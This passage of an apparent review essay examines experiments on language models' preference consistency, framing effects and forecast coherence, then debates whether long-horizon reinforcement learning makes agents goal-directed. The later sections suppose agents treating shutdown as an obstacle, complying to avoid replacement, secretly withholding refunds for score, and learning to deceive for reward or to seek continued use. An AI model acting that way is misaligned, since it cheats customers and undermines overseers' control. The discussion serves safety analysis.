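The effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), summarises the result and gives less weight to rankings the model seldom uses. Human answers to the moral dilemmas split into three rankings, with shares of 59%, 26% and 15%, for an effective number of 2.57. The first ranking protects children and pregnant women, and the second protects doctors, executives and others with high status. These answers came from many people, so they don't show that any one person has several rankings.

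The table shows the results for the moral dilemmas. The last column is the median excess shortfall across the eight combinations of wording and order.

| Chooser | Effective number of rankings | Excess shortfall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 7.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 8.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 (unreliable fit) | 3.9 |
| Humans | 2.57 | Not tested |
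| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.3 |

The figure for DeepSeek-R1 14B is close to five, the most the formula allowed. In tests on artificial data, the method worked well with up to four rankings and less well with five, so the exact number means little. Gemma 4 31B's choices are harder for the theory to explain. They fit one ranking best, but they are more inconsistent than one ranking plus noise should produce, so the fitted mixture doesn't account for all of the inconsistency.

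The mixture often predicts better than a single ranking. The researchers hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the formula to the rest, and repeated this for each fifth. In most cases the mixture predicted the hidden comparisons at least as well. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

A model can give several different rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Triples that included Denver broke strong stochastic transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% on average. These inconsistencies look like confusion about a fact. If the shop agent's rankings of suppliers shifted in the same way, the cause might be poor information about prices.

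Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found much less support for mixtures. They gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. Each description broke one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being. Each model judged six sets of descriptions, with the pairs shown in both orders, which made 60 sets of choices in total. The researchers read each model's probabilities for the answers "1" and "2" directly, so the results contain no sampling noise.

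In 36 of the 60 sets (60%), the principles the model favoured in each pair fitted a single ranking of all seven. Coin flips for the 21 pairs would produce a consistent ranking only about 0.24% of the time. Only 8 sets (13%) met the stricter test of also giving the favoured principle at least a 90% probability in every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. A mixture of rankings could reproduce the model's probabilities in only 13 sets (22%).

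A model can pass the single-ranking test and fail the mixture test. For example, it might always judge disloyalty worse than unfairness and unfairness worse than disrespect, but split 50–50 between disloyalty and disrespect. One ranking fits the option it picks more often in each pair, if a tie counts as agreement. But no mixture of rankings can produce the 50–50 split, because every ranking in the mixture would have to put disloyalty above unfairness and unfairness above disrespect, and therefore disloyalty above disrespect.

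The two studies can both be right, because a mixture can predict better than one ranking without being an exact description. Pooling may have made mixtures look more plausible. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the averages for four of the five models fitted both one ranking and a mixture. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the mixture test on its averages, although it had failed on all 12 individual sets. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to choices pooled across wordings and orders. Their separate tests within each wording and order show that the inconsistency is real, but not that several rankings cause it.

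### Adding an option that nobody should want

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and their standard deviation, a measure of risk. All twelve favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk over one with a lower return and higher risk. Their choices were also mostly transitive. When they favoured investment A over B and B over C, eleven of the models favoured A over C at least 95% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 85.7% of the time. Random choices would do so 50% of the time. A model that chooses consistently between pairs may still choose inconsistently when other options are added or removed.

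The weakest result was for independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this condition, if the shop agent is choosing between two suppliers and receives a third quote worse than both, its relative chances of choosing the first two should stay the same. The independence axiom of expected utility theory is a different condition, which concerns mixing gambles.

Buchanan and Foster added an investment that was worse than both of the others and calculated

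index = 2 / (1 + e^|d|),

where d is the change in the logarithm of the odds between the original two. An index of 1 means no change. The averages ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. An index of 0.122 corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15, enough to turn an even split into roughly 94% against 6%, while 0.920 corresponds to a change of about 17%. If a model already strongly favours one investment, though, even a large change in the odds may leave its favourite the same.

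A simple utility function still described many of the models' choices well. It gives an investment the value

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures dislike of risk. Every model disliked risk, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. Take a safe investment with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one with 12% and 30%. With β at 0.003, the safe one is worth about 5.6 and the risky one about 8.9. With β at 0.011, the values are about 4.5 and 0.5, so the choice reverses. A company that swapped one model for another could change how much risk its shop agent takes without changing the instructions.

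### The effects of scale and tuning

The evidence that larger models are more consistent is strongest for transitivity, and it comes mainly from Mazeika and colleagues. Their largest models date from 2024, and the finished models they compared differed in more than size. Among the seven smaller models that Chawla and colleagues tested, the smallest, OLMo 3 7B, had the largest excess shortfall on all four tasks. But larger and newer models did not always do better. On the moral dilemmas, the excess shortfall fell from 8.6 points in Gemma 3 12B to 3.3 in Gemma 4 31B, but rose from 3.9 in Qwen 2.5 14B to 8.6 in Qwen 3.6 35B.

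How consistent a model appears can also depend on the measure. Buchanan and Foster tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. In both families, the larger version was slightly more transitive but scored lower on independence of irrelevant alternatives. Both results may arise because the larger models are more decisive, meaning that they turn a given difference in value into a larger difference in the odds of choosing each option. A more decisive model would make fewer accidental reversals, but its choices would change more when an extra option shifts the values.

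*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of models before and after chat training. It tested five pairs of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, each a base model and a version tuned for chat or instructions. The models chose between gambles such as a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 and an 8-in-24 chance of $4.75. In most sets of gambles, each one offered a slightly smaller prize than the last and a slightly better chance of winning it. A chooser might take the bigger prize when the chances were close but the better chance when comparing the first gamble with the last, which would create a cycle.

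The experiment used five sets of gambles in six formats and ran 60,000 trials. For each model, set and format, the researchers tested whether the choices fitted a single ranking and whether they fitted a mixture of rankings. They counted a violation when the choices were more than about three times as probable under a model of choice that allowed cycles as under the one being tested. There were 11 violations in 600 tests, ten for the mixture and one for the single ranking. All 11 were in tuned models, and seven were in Llama 3 8B Instruct.

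This doesn't show that the base models had better-ordered preferences. A model that picks every option with equal probability passes both tests, because its choices fit total indifference or an even mixture of all rankings. The base models may have had hardly any preferences, and tuning may have given them stronger ones, some of them inconsistent. That would fit Berg and Kaiser's experiment, in which preference tuning greatly strengthened the effect of an internal good-or-bad signal on choices. Song and colleagues suspect that tuning caused the violations but did not isolate which part of the tuning was responsible.

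More targeted training can install a chosen utility function. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one to match the odds implied by a β of 0.0001 and the other to match those implied by a β of 0.0045. Unlike outcome-based reinforcement learning, this training scored the choices themselves. On new pairs of investments, the copies' choices implied values of 0.000087 and 0.00456, respectively. The first copy became more consistent on both transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, while the second became less consistent on both.

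### What forced choices leave out

These experiments provide little evidence about completeness. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's growing decisiveness as a sign of more complete preferences, and Buchanan and Foster's completeness score measures only whether the model gives one of the allowed answers. Neither measure distinguishes indifference from Thornley's preferential gaps. To distinguish them, researchers would have to find two options that the model chooses equally often and check whether adding a dollar to one makes the model favor it.

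Most of the experiments also recorded the model's answer before it could reason. Chawla and colleagues included models that reason first, and those models' choices were still inconsistent. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests all four axioms directly, and its results are covered in the later discussion of reasoning.

The options were also hypothetical, so choosing the kayak or an investment had no consequences. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, their largest models named the option with the highest fitted score just over 60% of the time. These were still only answers to questions, whereas a shop agent's preferences matter when it acts, such as by spending money or refusing a refund.

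## Effects of wording and context, and whether preferences guide action

A shop agent's ranking of outcomes is a poor guide to its behaviour if the ranking changes with the wording of an email, or if the agent doesn't act on it. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options in a question, which can give researchers a better estimate of what a model prefers. But this doesn't help the agent, which usually sees a choice once, in one order and one wording.

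### Option order

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas, each with two options labelled A and B. Every model answered each dilemma 40 times, half the time with the options swapped. The researchers counted a model as locked on a dilemma if it chose the same letter most often before and after the swap. A model with no preference would look locked on about 34% of dilemmas by chance.

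Claude Opus 4.8 was locked on 61% of the dilemmas when the researchers used a subscription command-line tool, 39% when they used the plain programming interface, and 22% when the model could reason first. DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate fell from 100% to 22% when it could reason.

On one dilemma, Opus 4.8 answered "B" every time, whichever order the options were in. Averaging over the two orders gives a 50–50 split, the same result that a model with evenly balanced values would produce. Mazeika and colleagues interpret such splits as indifference. But Opus 4.8's choices became much more one-sided through the plain interface, so at least some of its apparent neutrality came from how the researchers accessed the model.

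Averaging over both orders works better when order makes a choice more likely without determining it. Suppose the shop agent picks cases over lamps 80% of the time when cases come first and 60% when lamps do. The bias helps each product equally when it is listed first, so the average of 70% is a fair estimate of the preference. Buchanan and Foster found that order mattered most when two investments were close in value, so order should mainly decide choices in which little is at stake for the model.

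Order effects also account for some of the cycles in models' choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks at a time and then start on the one they chose. When the options were questions to answer, six models had such a strong position bias that they would pick the option in one position at least 76% of the time when the questions were equally attractive. More capable models had fewer cycles, but this trend weakened moderately when the researchers excluded those six, and it was no longer statistically significant by one of their two measures of correlation. When the options were workplace tasks, a similar exclusion left no clear trend. More capable models may therefore be more consistent partly because they have less position bias.

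### Gains, losses and paraphrases

A program that is certain to save 200 of 600 people can also be described as certain to let 400 die. People tend to choose this program when they read the first description, but to gamble on saving everyone when they read the second. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested for this effect in six models from 2024 and 2025, using four scenarios, each worded both ways. The models answered without reasoning.

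All six models chose the certain option less often under loss wording, by between 27 and 79 percentage points. GPT-4.1, for example, chose it every time under gain wording and 38% of the time under loss wording. The researchers randomised which option came first, and loss wording made the gamble more attractive in either position, so a habit of picking one letter cannot explain the gap. Averaged across the two wordings, GPT-4.1 chose the certain option 69% of the time, which doesn't describe its behaviour under either.

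More information reduced the effect in some models. When the models could first read four short cards about the options' costs, timing and other features, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, so they may have narrowed GPT-4.1's gap by giving it a reason to choose the certain option regardless of the wording.

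Newer models show a milder effect when they give advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether someone should take a risky step, such as having a treatment or making an investment. One version of each question gave the chance of success, such as 80%, and another gave the 20% chance of not succeeding. The models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

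The answer changed in 32.4% of cases, but only 0.63% of cases switched between yes and no. In the most common change, a model gave an uncertain answer under gain wording and answered no under loss wording. The rate was 63% for GPT-4o-mini, 33% for GPT-5 and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a smaller follow-up with three models, the effect persisted under conversational paraphrases and was larger than the variation between repeated answers to the same question. Putting the probability into a standard form reduced the rate of changes from 34% to 7%.

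In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found a sharper division among 20 models choosing between gambles. The order of the options and gain or loss wording strongly affected conversational models but barely affected reasoning models. This seems to differ from the result for GPT-5, which may be because the tasks differ. The gambles had explicit payoffs and probabilities, so a model could calculate each one's average payoff and ignore the wording. A model can't do that calculation when asked whether someone should change careers on a 40% chance of success.

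Other changes of wording can also shift a measured preference. Buchanan and Foster presented the same kinds of investments in several formats and estimated each model's dislike of risk, β, separately for each format. For Qwen 3 14B, β was 0.0021 when sentences described the investments and 0.0039 when a compact table did. Their formula values an investment at μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the return and σ is the standard deviation. If the alternative is a safer investment with a 6% return and a 10% standard deviation, the first β implies that the model would accept a standard deviation of up to about 53% to earn a 12% return, while the second implies a limit of about 39%. Gemma 4 31B's β barely differed between the table (0.0044) and the baseline format (0.0045). Averaging Qwen's β across formats would understate how cautiously a shop agent built on it behaves when it receives quotes in a table.

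### Roles and surrounding details

An assigned role often contains an instruction. An agent told to act as a cautious buyer should take fewer risks, so a change in its choices may reflect obedience rather than a failure of invariance. Role differences that carry less instruction can still affect how well a model works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman told models that they were either "world-class" or "skilled" at a writing task. Judges who didn't know which label a model had received preferred the "world-class" model's writing 61% of the time. The label changed the quality of the work, but this doesn't show that it changed the models' preferences.

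Details about a purchase can change what a model chooses. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practicality. Describing the purchase as a special treat rather than a normal one raised the rate of premium choices by 248%. Paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account raised it by 36%, which would take a rate of 20% to about 27%.

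Only the gift card effect is a clear failure of invariance, because a dollar on a gift card usually buys as much as a dollar in the bank. Someone who wants a treat, however, may well want a better product. Averaging over the two payment methods would not remove the gift card effect, because the card makes the premium product more attractive wherever that product appears in the list.

Social context raises the same question of relevance. In research for the Federal Reserve, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models divide money between themselves and another party. Most models favoured equal splits, but hiding the social context shifted their choices toward keeping more. This could be reasonable if the models no longer thought anyone else would lose out. The shop agent might likewise treat a refund differently when it appears as a line in a spreadsheet than when an angry customer asks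 for it in a letter.

### Forecasts that guarantee a loss

Inconsistency is easier to define in a model's probabilities than in its preferences, because logic determines how the probabilities should fit together. Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. A bettor can then use a Dutch book like the earlier one to make a certain profit of $0.10, by selling the agent a $1 ticket on each outcome for a total of $1.10. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) use the same numbers in *From Prompts to Posteriors* to explain that the agent has broken the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1.

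The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that this connection is general. For any finite set of events, an agent's stated probabilities are open to a Dutch book exactly when no probability distribution fits them all. One direction has a short proof. If some distribution fits, every bet at the agent's prices has an average profit of zero under that distribution, as does every combination of those bets. A combination that won in every outcome would have a positive average profit, so no such combination exists.

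Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turned the theorem into a measure of inconsistency. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model gives to event i, and let bᵢ be the bettor's stake on that event, which is negative for a bet against it. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The largest guaranteed profit is

profit = max over b of [min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

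Without the limit on total stakes, the bettor could increase the profit indefinitely by betting more. Linear programming, a standard method, finds the best bets. In the rain example, the bettor stakes half a unit against each event and gains 0.05 either way. The smallest change that would make the forecasts consistent is also 0.05 each, which moves them to 0.55 and 0.45.

For 100 combinations of stock and date, Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the stock's last 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked, in separate conversations, for the probability of each of the 14 events made up of one, two or three ranges. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. The last figure should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two. A bettor who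 split their stake equally among three bets at these probabilities would gain about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, though the more consistent ones also tended to be more accurate. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow would be perfectly consistent.

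The researchers then added irrelevant remarks to GPT-OSS-120B's prompts, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Most of the seven remarks increased the guaranteed profit. The largest increases, up to about tenfold, came from a remark expressing optimism and from an uninformed guess that the probability was around 70%. Even a tenfold increase would leave the profit at about 2 cents per dollar. The researchers did not repeat this test on the other models.

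A remark that changed the model's view of the stock wouldn't necessarily make its forecasts inconsistent. It could raise the probability of a gain and lower the probability of a loss by the same amount. But if the guess of 70% raised both answers, their sum would exceed 100%, and a bettor could profit.

Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five attempts 95% of the time. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed almost all of the inconsistency, so the model could apparently make its forecasts consistent when it made them together. A shop agent whose scaffold sends related questions to separate helper models would lose this advantage.

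### The same probability calculated two ways

Another test checks whether a model's direct forecast matches the forecast implied by its other answers. Suppose the shop agent thinks there is a 70% chance that a new supplier is reliable. It gives a reliable supplier a 90% chance of delivering on time and an unreliable one a 40% chance. By the law of total probability, the chance of an on-time delivery is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. If the agent says 65% when asked directly, its answers conflict.

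Potash (2026) applied this test to seven frontier models in *Latent Coherence*. Each question came with a set of records, such as a news source's past reports, and the models had to infer something the records didn't state, such as whether the source was careful. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation and measured the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The supplier example has a gap of 0.48. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

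Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings, to distinguish noise, where the gap moves around zero as the wording changes, from persistent inconsistency, where it stays on the same side of zero. The table gives the average gap, an estimate of the persistent part on the reworded questions, and the average amount of reasoning per answer. The persistent part can be larger than the average gap because the two columns use different averages and sets of questions.

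| Model | Average gap | Persistent part | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The largest average gap is about four and a half times the smallest. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same average gap, but GLM's inconsistency comes mostly from changes in wording, so averaging over several versions of a question would reduce it. Gemini's inconsistency largely persists across wordings, so much of it would remain after averaging. This persistent part was clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, but the estimates for the other three models were too uncertain to tell.

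The amount of reasoning did not predict consistency. The two most consistent models used the fewest tokens, and when a model reasoned longer about one wording of a question than another, its gap was no smaller. Potash did not test the models with reasoning switched off.

All seven models did well when the question could be answered from the records with a simple calculation. The gaps grew when a model had to interpret words such as "usually" or combine several linked claims. Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, so an owner could use this test to find unreliable forecasts before the outcomes are known. The test would miss forecasts that are wrong but consistent with each other.

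### Whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer

A model could rank outcomes consistently in every wording and still do nothing to bring about the ones it ranks highly. By Ngo and colleagues' standard, a system with a goal chooses actions for their predicted results, so the goal should affect what the system does. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model's preferences affect its actions by making an outcome depend on how well the model did its work.

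They first measured the preferences of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The models chose between outcomes in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and government policies. They fitted a utility function for each model and domain, as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and these functions correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

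The models then wrote essays, grant proposal summaries and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese text into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The two versions of each prompt differed only in that outcome, which came from the top third of that model's ranking in one and the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each was tied to.

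Across 8,400 pairs, the judges preferred the entry written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, excluding ties. This is consistent with chance (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

The models might already have been doing their best, or the judges might have been unable to see a difference. The researchers ran further comparisons to check:

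| Entry being tested | Compared with | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured outcome | Disfavoured outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for maximum effort | Same prompt without the plea | 76.8% |
| Favoured outcome | The ordinary prompt used in the effort test | 48.6% |
| Harmful cause | Competition with no stated cause | 40.5% |

A plea for effort reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so most of the models could do better and the judges could detect the improvement. The models also did worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they could respond to an outcome described in the prompt. But a larger difference in fitted utility didn't lead to a larger difference in quality. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than having nothing at stake. Letting the models reason made no difference on the essay task, the only task where the researchers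 tried it.

One possible explanation is that the models didn't believe the sponsor's promise. The models' response to harmful causes is some evidence against this, but a model could react to a description of a weapon out of habit without expecting anyone to build it. The study left out the most capable models because of their cost, so it doesn't rule out that those models' preferences affect their effort.

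### Where stated preferences do predict behaviour

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that models do act on their preferences. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, they measured how five frontier models ranked 72 possible recipients of donations, and asked the models in separate conversations where a user should donate. The advice closely matched the rankings, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused more often when asked for advice involving recipients they ranked low.

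The link mostly disappeared when the models had to perform a task for a recipient's benefit. On a reading test, two models were slightly more accurate when correct answers would help a recipient they liked, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear effect. The most strongly affected model's accuracy was 88.9% for its least favoured recipient and 89.5% for its most favoured. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks with tools, but they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

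In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) report a stronger link to performance. They asked five older models to rate their motivation for various tasks, and the ratings predicted which tasks the models would choose. The ratings also correlated with the judged quality of the work, at between 0.33 and 0.41. But this correlation is across different tasks, whereas Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only the reward. A model may rate explaining code highly because it is good at it, and give counting to a billion a low rating because it can't do it.

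Another experiment by Nahum and colleagues fits this explanation. Promising a $1,000 reward for a task made the models much more likely to choose it, but encouraging prompts like this didn't consistently improve their work.

The same distinction could reconcile most of these results. Asking a model which charity deserves a donation is close to asking which charity it prefers, so the same tendencies can produce both answers. Wang and colleagues found strong preferences in a similar situation, where the models' choices decided what they would work on. Most models, for example, were more inclined to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious than when it was creative. To write a better essay to help a favoured charity, a model also has to connect the quality of its work to the result and put in more effort for that reason.

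Even a model's choices between outcomes don't always predict what it will do in a new setting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to preference questions with their play in three games that set private gain against the common good. Without an assigned persona, the models favoured their own payoff more than their earlier answers had suggested. Their choices in one game helped predict their choices in another. For the shop agent, past decisions about refunds may be better evidence of how it will act than its answers to questions about fairness.

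Training may explain why preferences affect choices more than effort. Preference tuning and outcome-based reinforcement learning reward good work whoever benefits from it. A model that worked less hard for disfavoured customers would earn lower scores, while a mild preference between two charities might not affect its score. Slama and colleagues similarly suggest that training for helpfulness may suppress the effect of preferences on performance. They also suggest that the preferences may be shallow associations, strong enough to produce a consistent ranking but too weak to guide a long task. Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the tests on copies of a model with different amounts of helpfulness training. If the training suppresses a real motive, the copies with less of it should work harder for the outcomes they prefer.

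## Reinforcement learning on long tasks

An agent running a shop will probably not end the month with much money if it drops its goal whenever something unexpected happens. In 2023 the AI researcher Nate Soares used this idea to argue more generally that AI systems able to do long tasks will behave as if they want things. Developers now reward agents for the results of long tasks, so his argument applies to current training.

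### From long tasks to wanting

Soares counts a system as wanting an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This definition covers only behaviour, and he makes no claim about what the system feels or how it works inside. His argument has four steps:

1. Long tasks in the real world involve obstacles that nobody can foresee.
2. To succeed at such a task, a system must keep steering back to one target after each obstacle.
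3. Training on long tasks rewards success, so it makes this steering more common.
4. So a system that training has made good at long tasks will behave as if it wants something.

Unforeseen obstacles make it impractical to write a complete plan in advance. Suppose one of three things goes wrong in the shop each day: a late delivery, a rival's price cut or an angry customer. A plan covering every possible 30-day month would need 3³⁰ branches, or about 206 trillion. So the agent has to see what happens and then work out what to do next.

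The longer the task, the more it matters that the agent returns to its goal after each obstacle. Suppose an agent meets 60 obstacles in a month-long task, and each has a 5% chance of permanently diverting it. The agent then has only a 4.6% chance of still pursuing its goal at the end. Cutting the risk per obstacle to 0.1% raises that chance to 94%. On a short task with three obstacles, the same improvement raises it only from 86% to 99.7%. Training on long tasks should therefore reward persistence much more strongly than training on short ones.

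Some long tasks need little steering, however. The fixed-rule vending program described earlier has no goals, but it earned more than most of the agents it competed with, presumably because its rules covered most of what happened in the simulation. Soares's argument is stronger for tasks such as starting a company, where no fixed set of rules would be enough.

Soares adds that the target may not be the one the developers trained for, just as people invented birth control even though evolution had selected them for leaving descendants. He worries that an agent with a general skill at removing obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. Whether this worry is justified depends on where the agent's target comes from, which the four steps don't specify.

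### Answering a question is not wanting the answer

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, replied that a system can be good at answering "Which action would maximise X?" without wanting X. If it answers equally well when asked about Y, its goal comes from the question.

Suppose the shop's owner asks a model every morning which action would most increase the final balance, and then takes that action. The model adapts to each day's surprises, so the shop as a whole steers toward a high balance. If the owner asked the next day how to make customers happiest, the shop would pursue that instead. By Soares's definition, the shop would first want money and then want happy customers, but its owner would control what it wanted.

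Christiano argues that people's control over what an AI wants is what matters, because arguments about AI risk rely on people being unable to choose or test it. Few people dispute that language models already find ways around obstacles when given a task. In his view, Soares shows that a system wants things in a weak sense, then treats it as having the dangers of a system that wants things in a stronger sense.

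One defender of Soares answered that wanting comes in degrees, and that prompts and scaffolds increase the degree to which today's models want things. The defender preferred to define wanting by behaviour and treat the visibility and controllability of an AI's wants as a separate question. On this view, much of the disagreement is about how visible and controllable those wants will be.

Another participant suggested training agents for long tasks without rewarding final outcomes. A person could rate each hour of the agent's work by how well it seemed to serve a six-month objective. The agent would then be more likely to aim at impressing the rater than at the outcome six months away. It might perform somewhat worse, because the rater's idea of a good hour won't always match what works. But training on distant outcomes is also inefficient, since each rollout takes so long to produce one score.

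Christiano does expect more powerful systems to want things in the stronger sense, because he thinks a system that earns high reward in many settings is likely to want reward itself, or something that was correlated with reward throughout training. He expects this tendency to grow with general competence and sees no special connection to long tasks.

### Whether the task or the model must be coherent

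A related exchange began when the writer 1a3orn questioned whether making AI systems more capable must also make them more coherent. People who want to get more done try to earn money, take courses and befriend powerful people, while people trying to resolve their inner conflicts might reflect for a long time on what they have really wanted. Some who pursue inner harmony achieve little else. Both pursuits take effort, and 1a3orn suspects that an AI would also have to trade capability against coherence.

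A critic replied that coherence is a requirement of tasks rather than of minds. Any process that completes a complicated task must direct all its actions at finishing it. The longer the task and the more actions it takes, the more the process will resemble an agent with that task as its goal.

1a3orn mostly accepted this, but pointed out that the process may be a single rollout. A model's weights could contain a disordered mix of habits and partial aims, while each rollout is coherent because of its instruction, its notes and the work already done. If the shop agent reads "maximise the final balance" at the top of its context on every step, its behaviour over the month can be coherent even if the weights store no lasting interest in money.

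A company can similarly pursue a ten-year plan even though most of its employees care mainly about their salaries and their own projects. A participant in the discussion of Soares's argument objected that carrying out the plan still depends on wanting, because managers create incentives that make employees want to satisfy them. But an employee who wants to please the boss will switch to a different plan when the boss does.

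The critic also argued that minds should become coherent. If only some of a model's tendencies look far ahead, those can plan to bring the others under control, so they should come to dominate. 1a3orn answered that a mind's own plans are only one influence on how it develops, and usually a weaker one than its data and environment. Training might never reward looking far ahead, or it might reward tendencies that keep such plans in check.

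The two sides also disagreed about current models. 1a3orn said they are like the task-finishing agent described earlier, which completes each instruction but doesn't seek out more work. A researcher who had tested OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet countered with experiments that varied the setup to rule out confusion and instruction-following as explanations. The researcher argued that the results make sense only if the models had some preference about what happens after the rollout.

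### Three possible results of long training

Training on long tasks could produce goal persistence, reward-seeking or a cross-context goal. These can look alike while a rollout goes as expected, but they lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. In the table, the shop agent starts with instructions to maximise its balance.

| Result of training | When the owner then asks it to clear old stock at a loss | When withholding a refund would raise its score and nobody would notice |
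|---|---|---|
| Goal persistence alone | It clears the stock and keeps at it until the stock is gone. | Its choice depends on how it understands the instruction. |
| Reward-seeking | It clears the stock if it expects the score to depend on that. | It withholds the refund. |
| A cross-context goal of collecting money | It looks for a way to avoid the loss, or complies to avoid being replaced. | It withholds the refund. |

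Which result training favours should depend partly on how much the tasks vary. If every training task rewards profit, an agent that always wants money scores as well as one that follows instructions. If half the tasks instead reward clearing stock at any price, an agent with a fixed desire for money would do badly on those, unless it hid that desire and cleared the stock anyway. Varied training therefore favours taking the target from the instruction. It doesn't select against reward-seeking, because an agent that works out what each task rewards would do well on both kinds.

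### How far ahead a reward-seeker would look

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, accepts that training could easily teach models to deceive people for reward. But in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that the length of training tasks limits the goals such a model would learn. He expects developers to use reinforcement learning on tasks lasting a week or a month at most. By default, this should teach a model to take any opportunity to raise its score within that period. In his view, a plan to take over the world makes sense only for a goal that extends much further into the future.

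In the shop, the agent receives its score on day 30. An agent that cares only about that score might stop restocking on day 27 and ignore complaints that won't affect it until day 35. The owner would want to prevent this, but the agent would have no reason to seek power for use next year.

*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes a wider family of motives, which Mallen's behavioral selection model had grouped together. A fitness-seeker wants whatever leads training to reinforce its behaviour, or something close to it. It might want to get a high reward for the whole episode, to get a high return on its current action, or to be the model that people keep using. An episode here means a set of actions that share a reward. This is usually one rollout, but a model that writes code and then earns a separate reward for reviewing it has been through two episodes.

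The return on an action at time t is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

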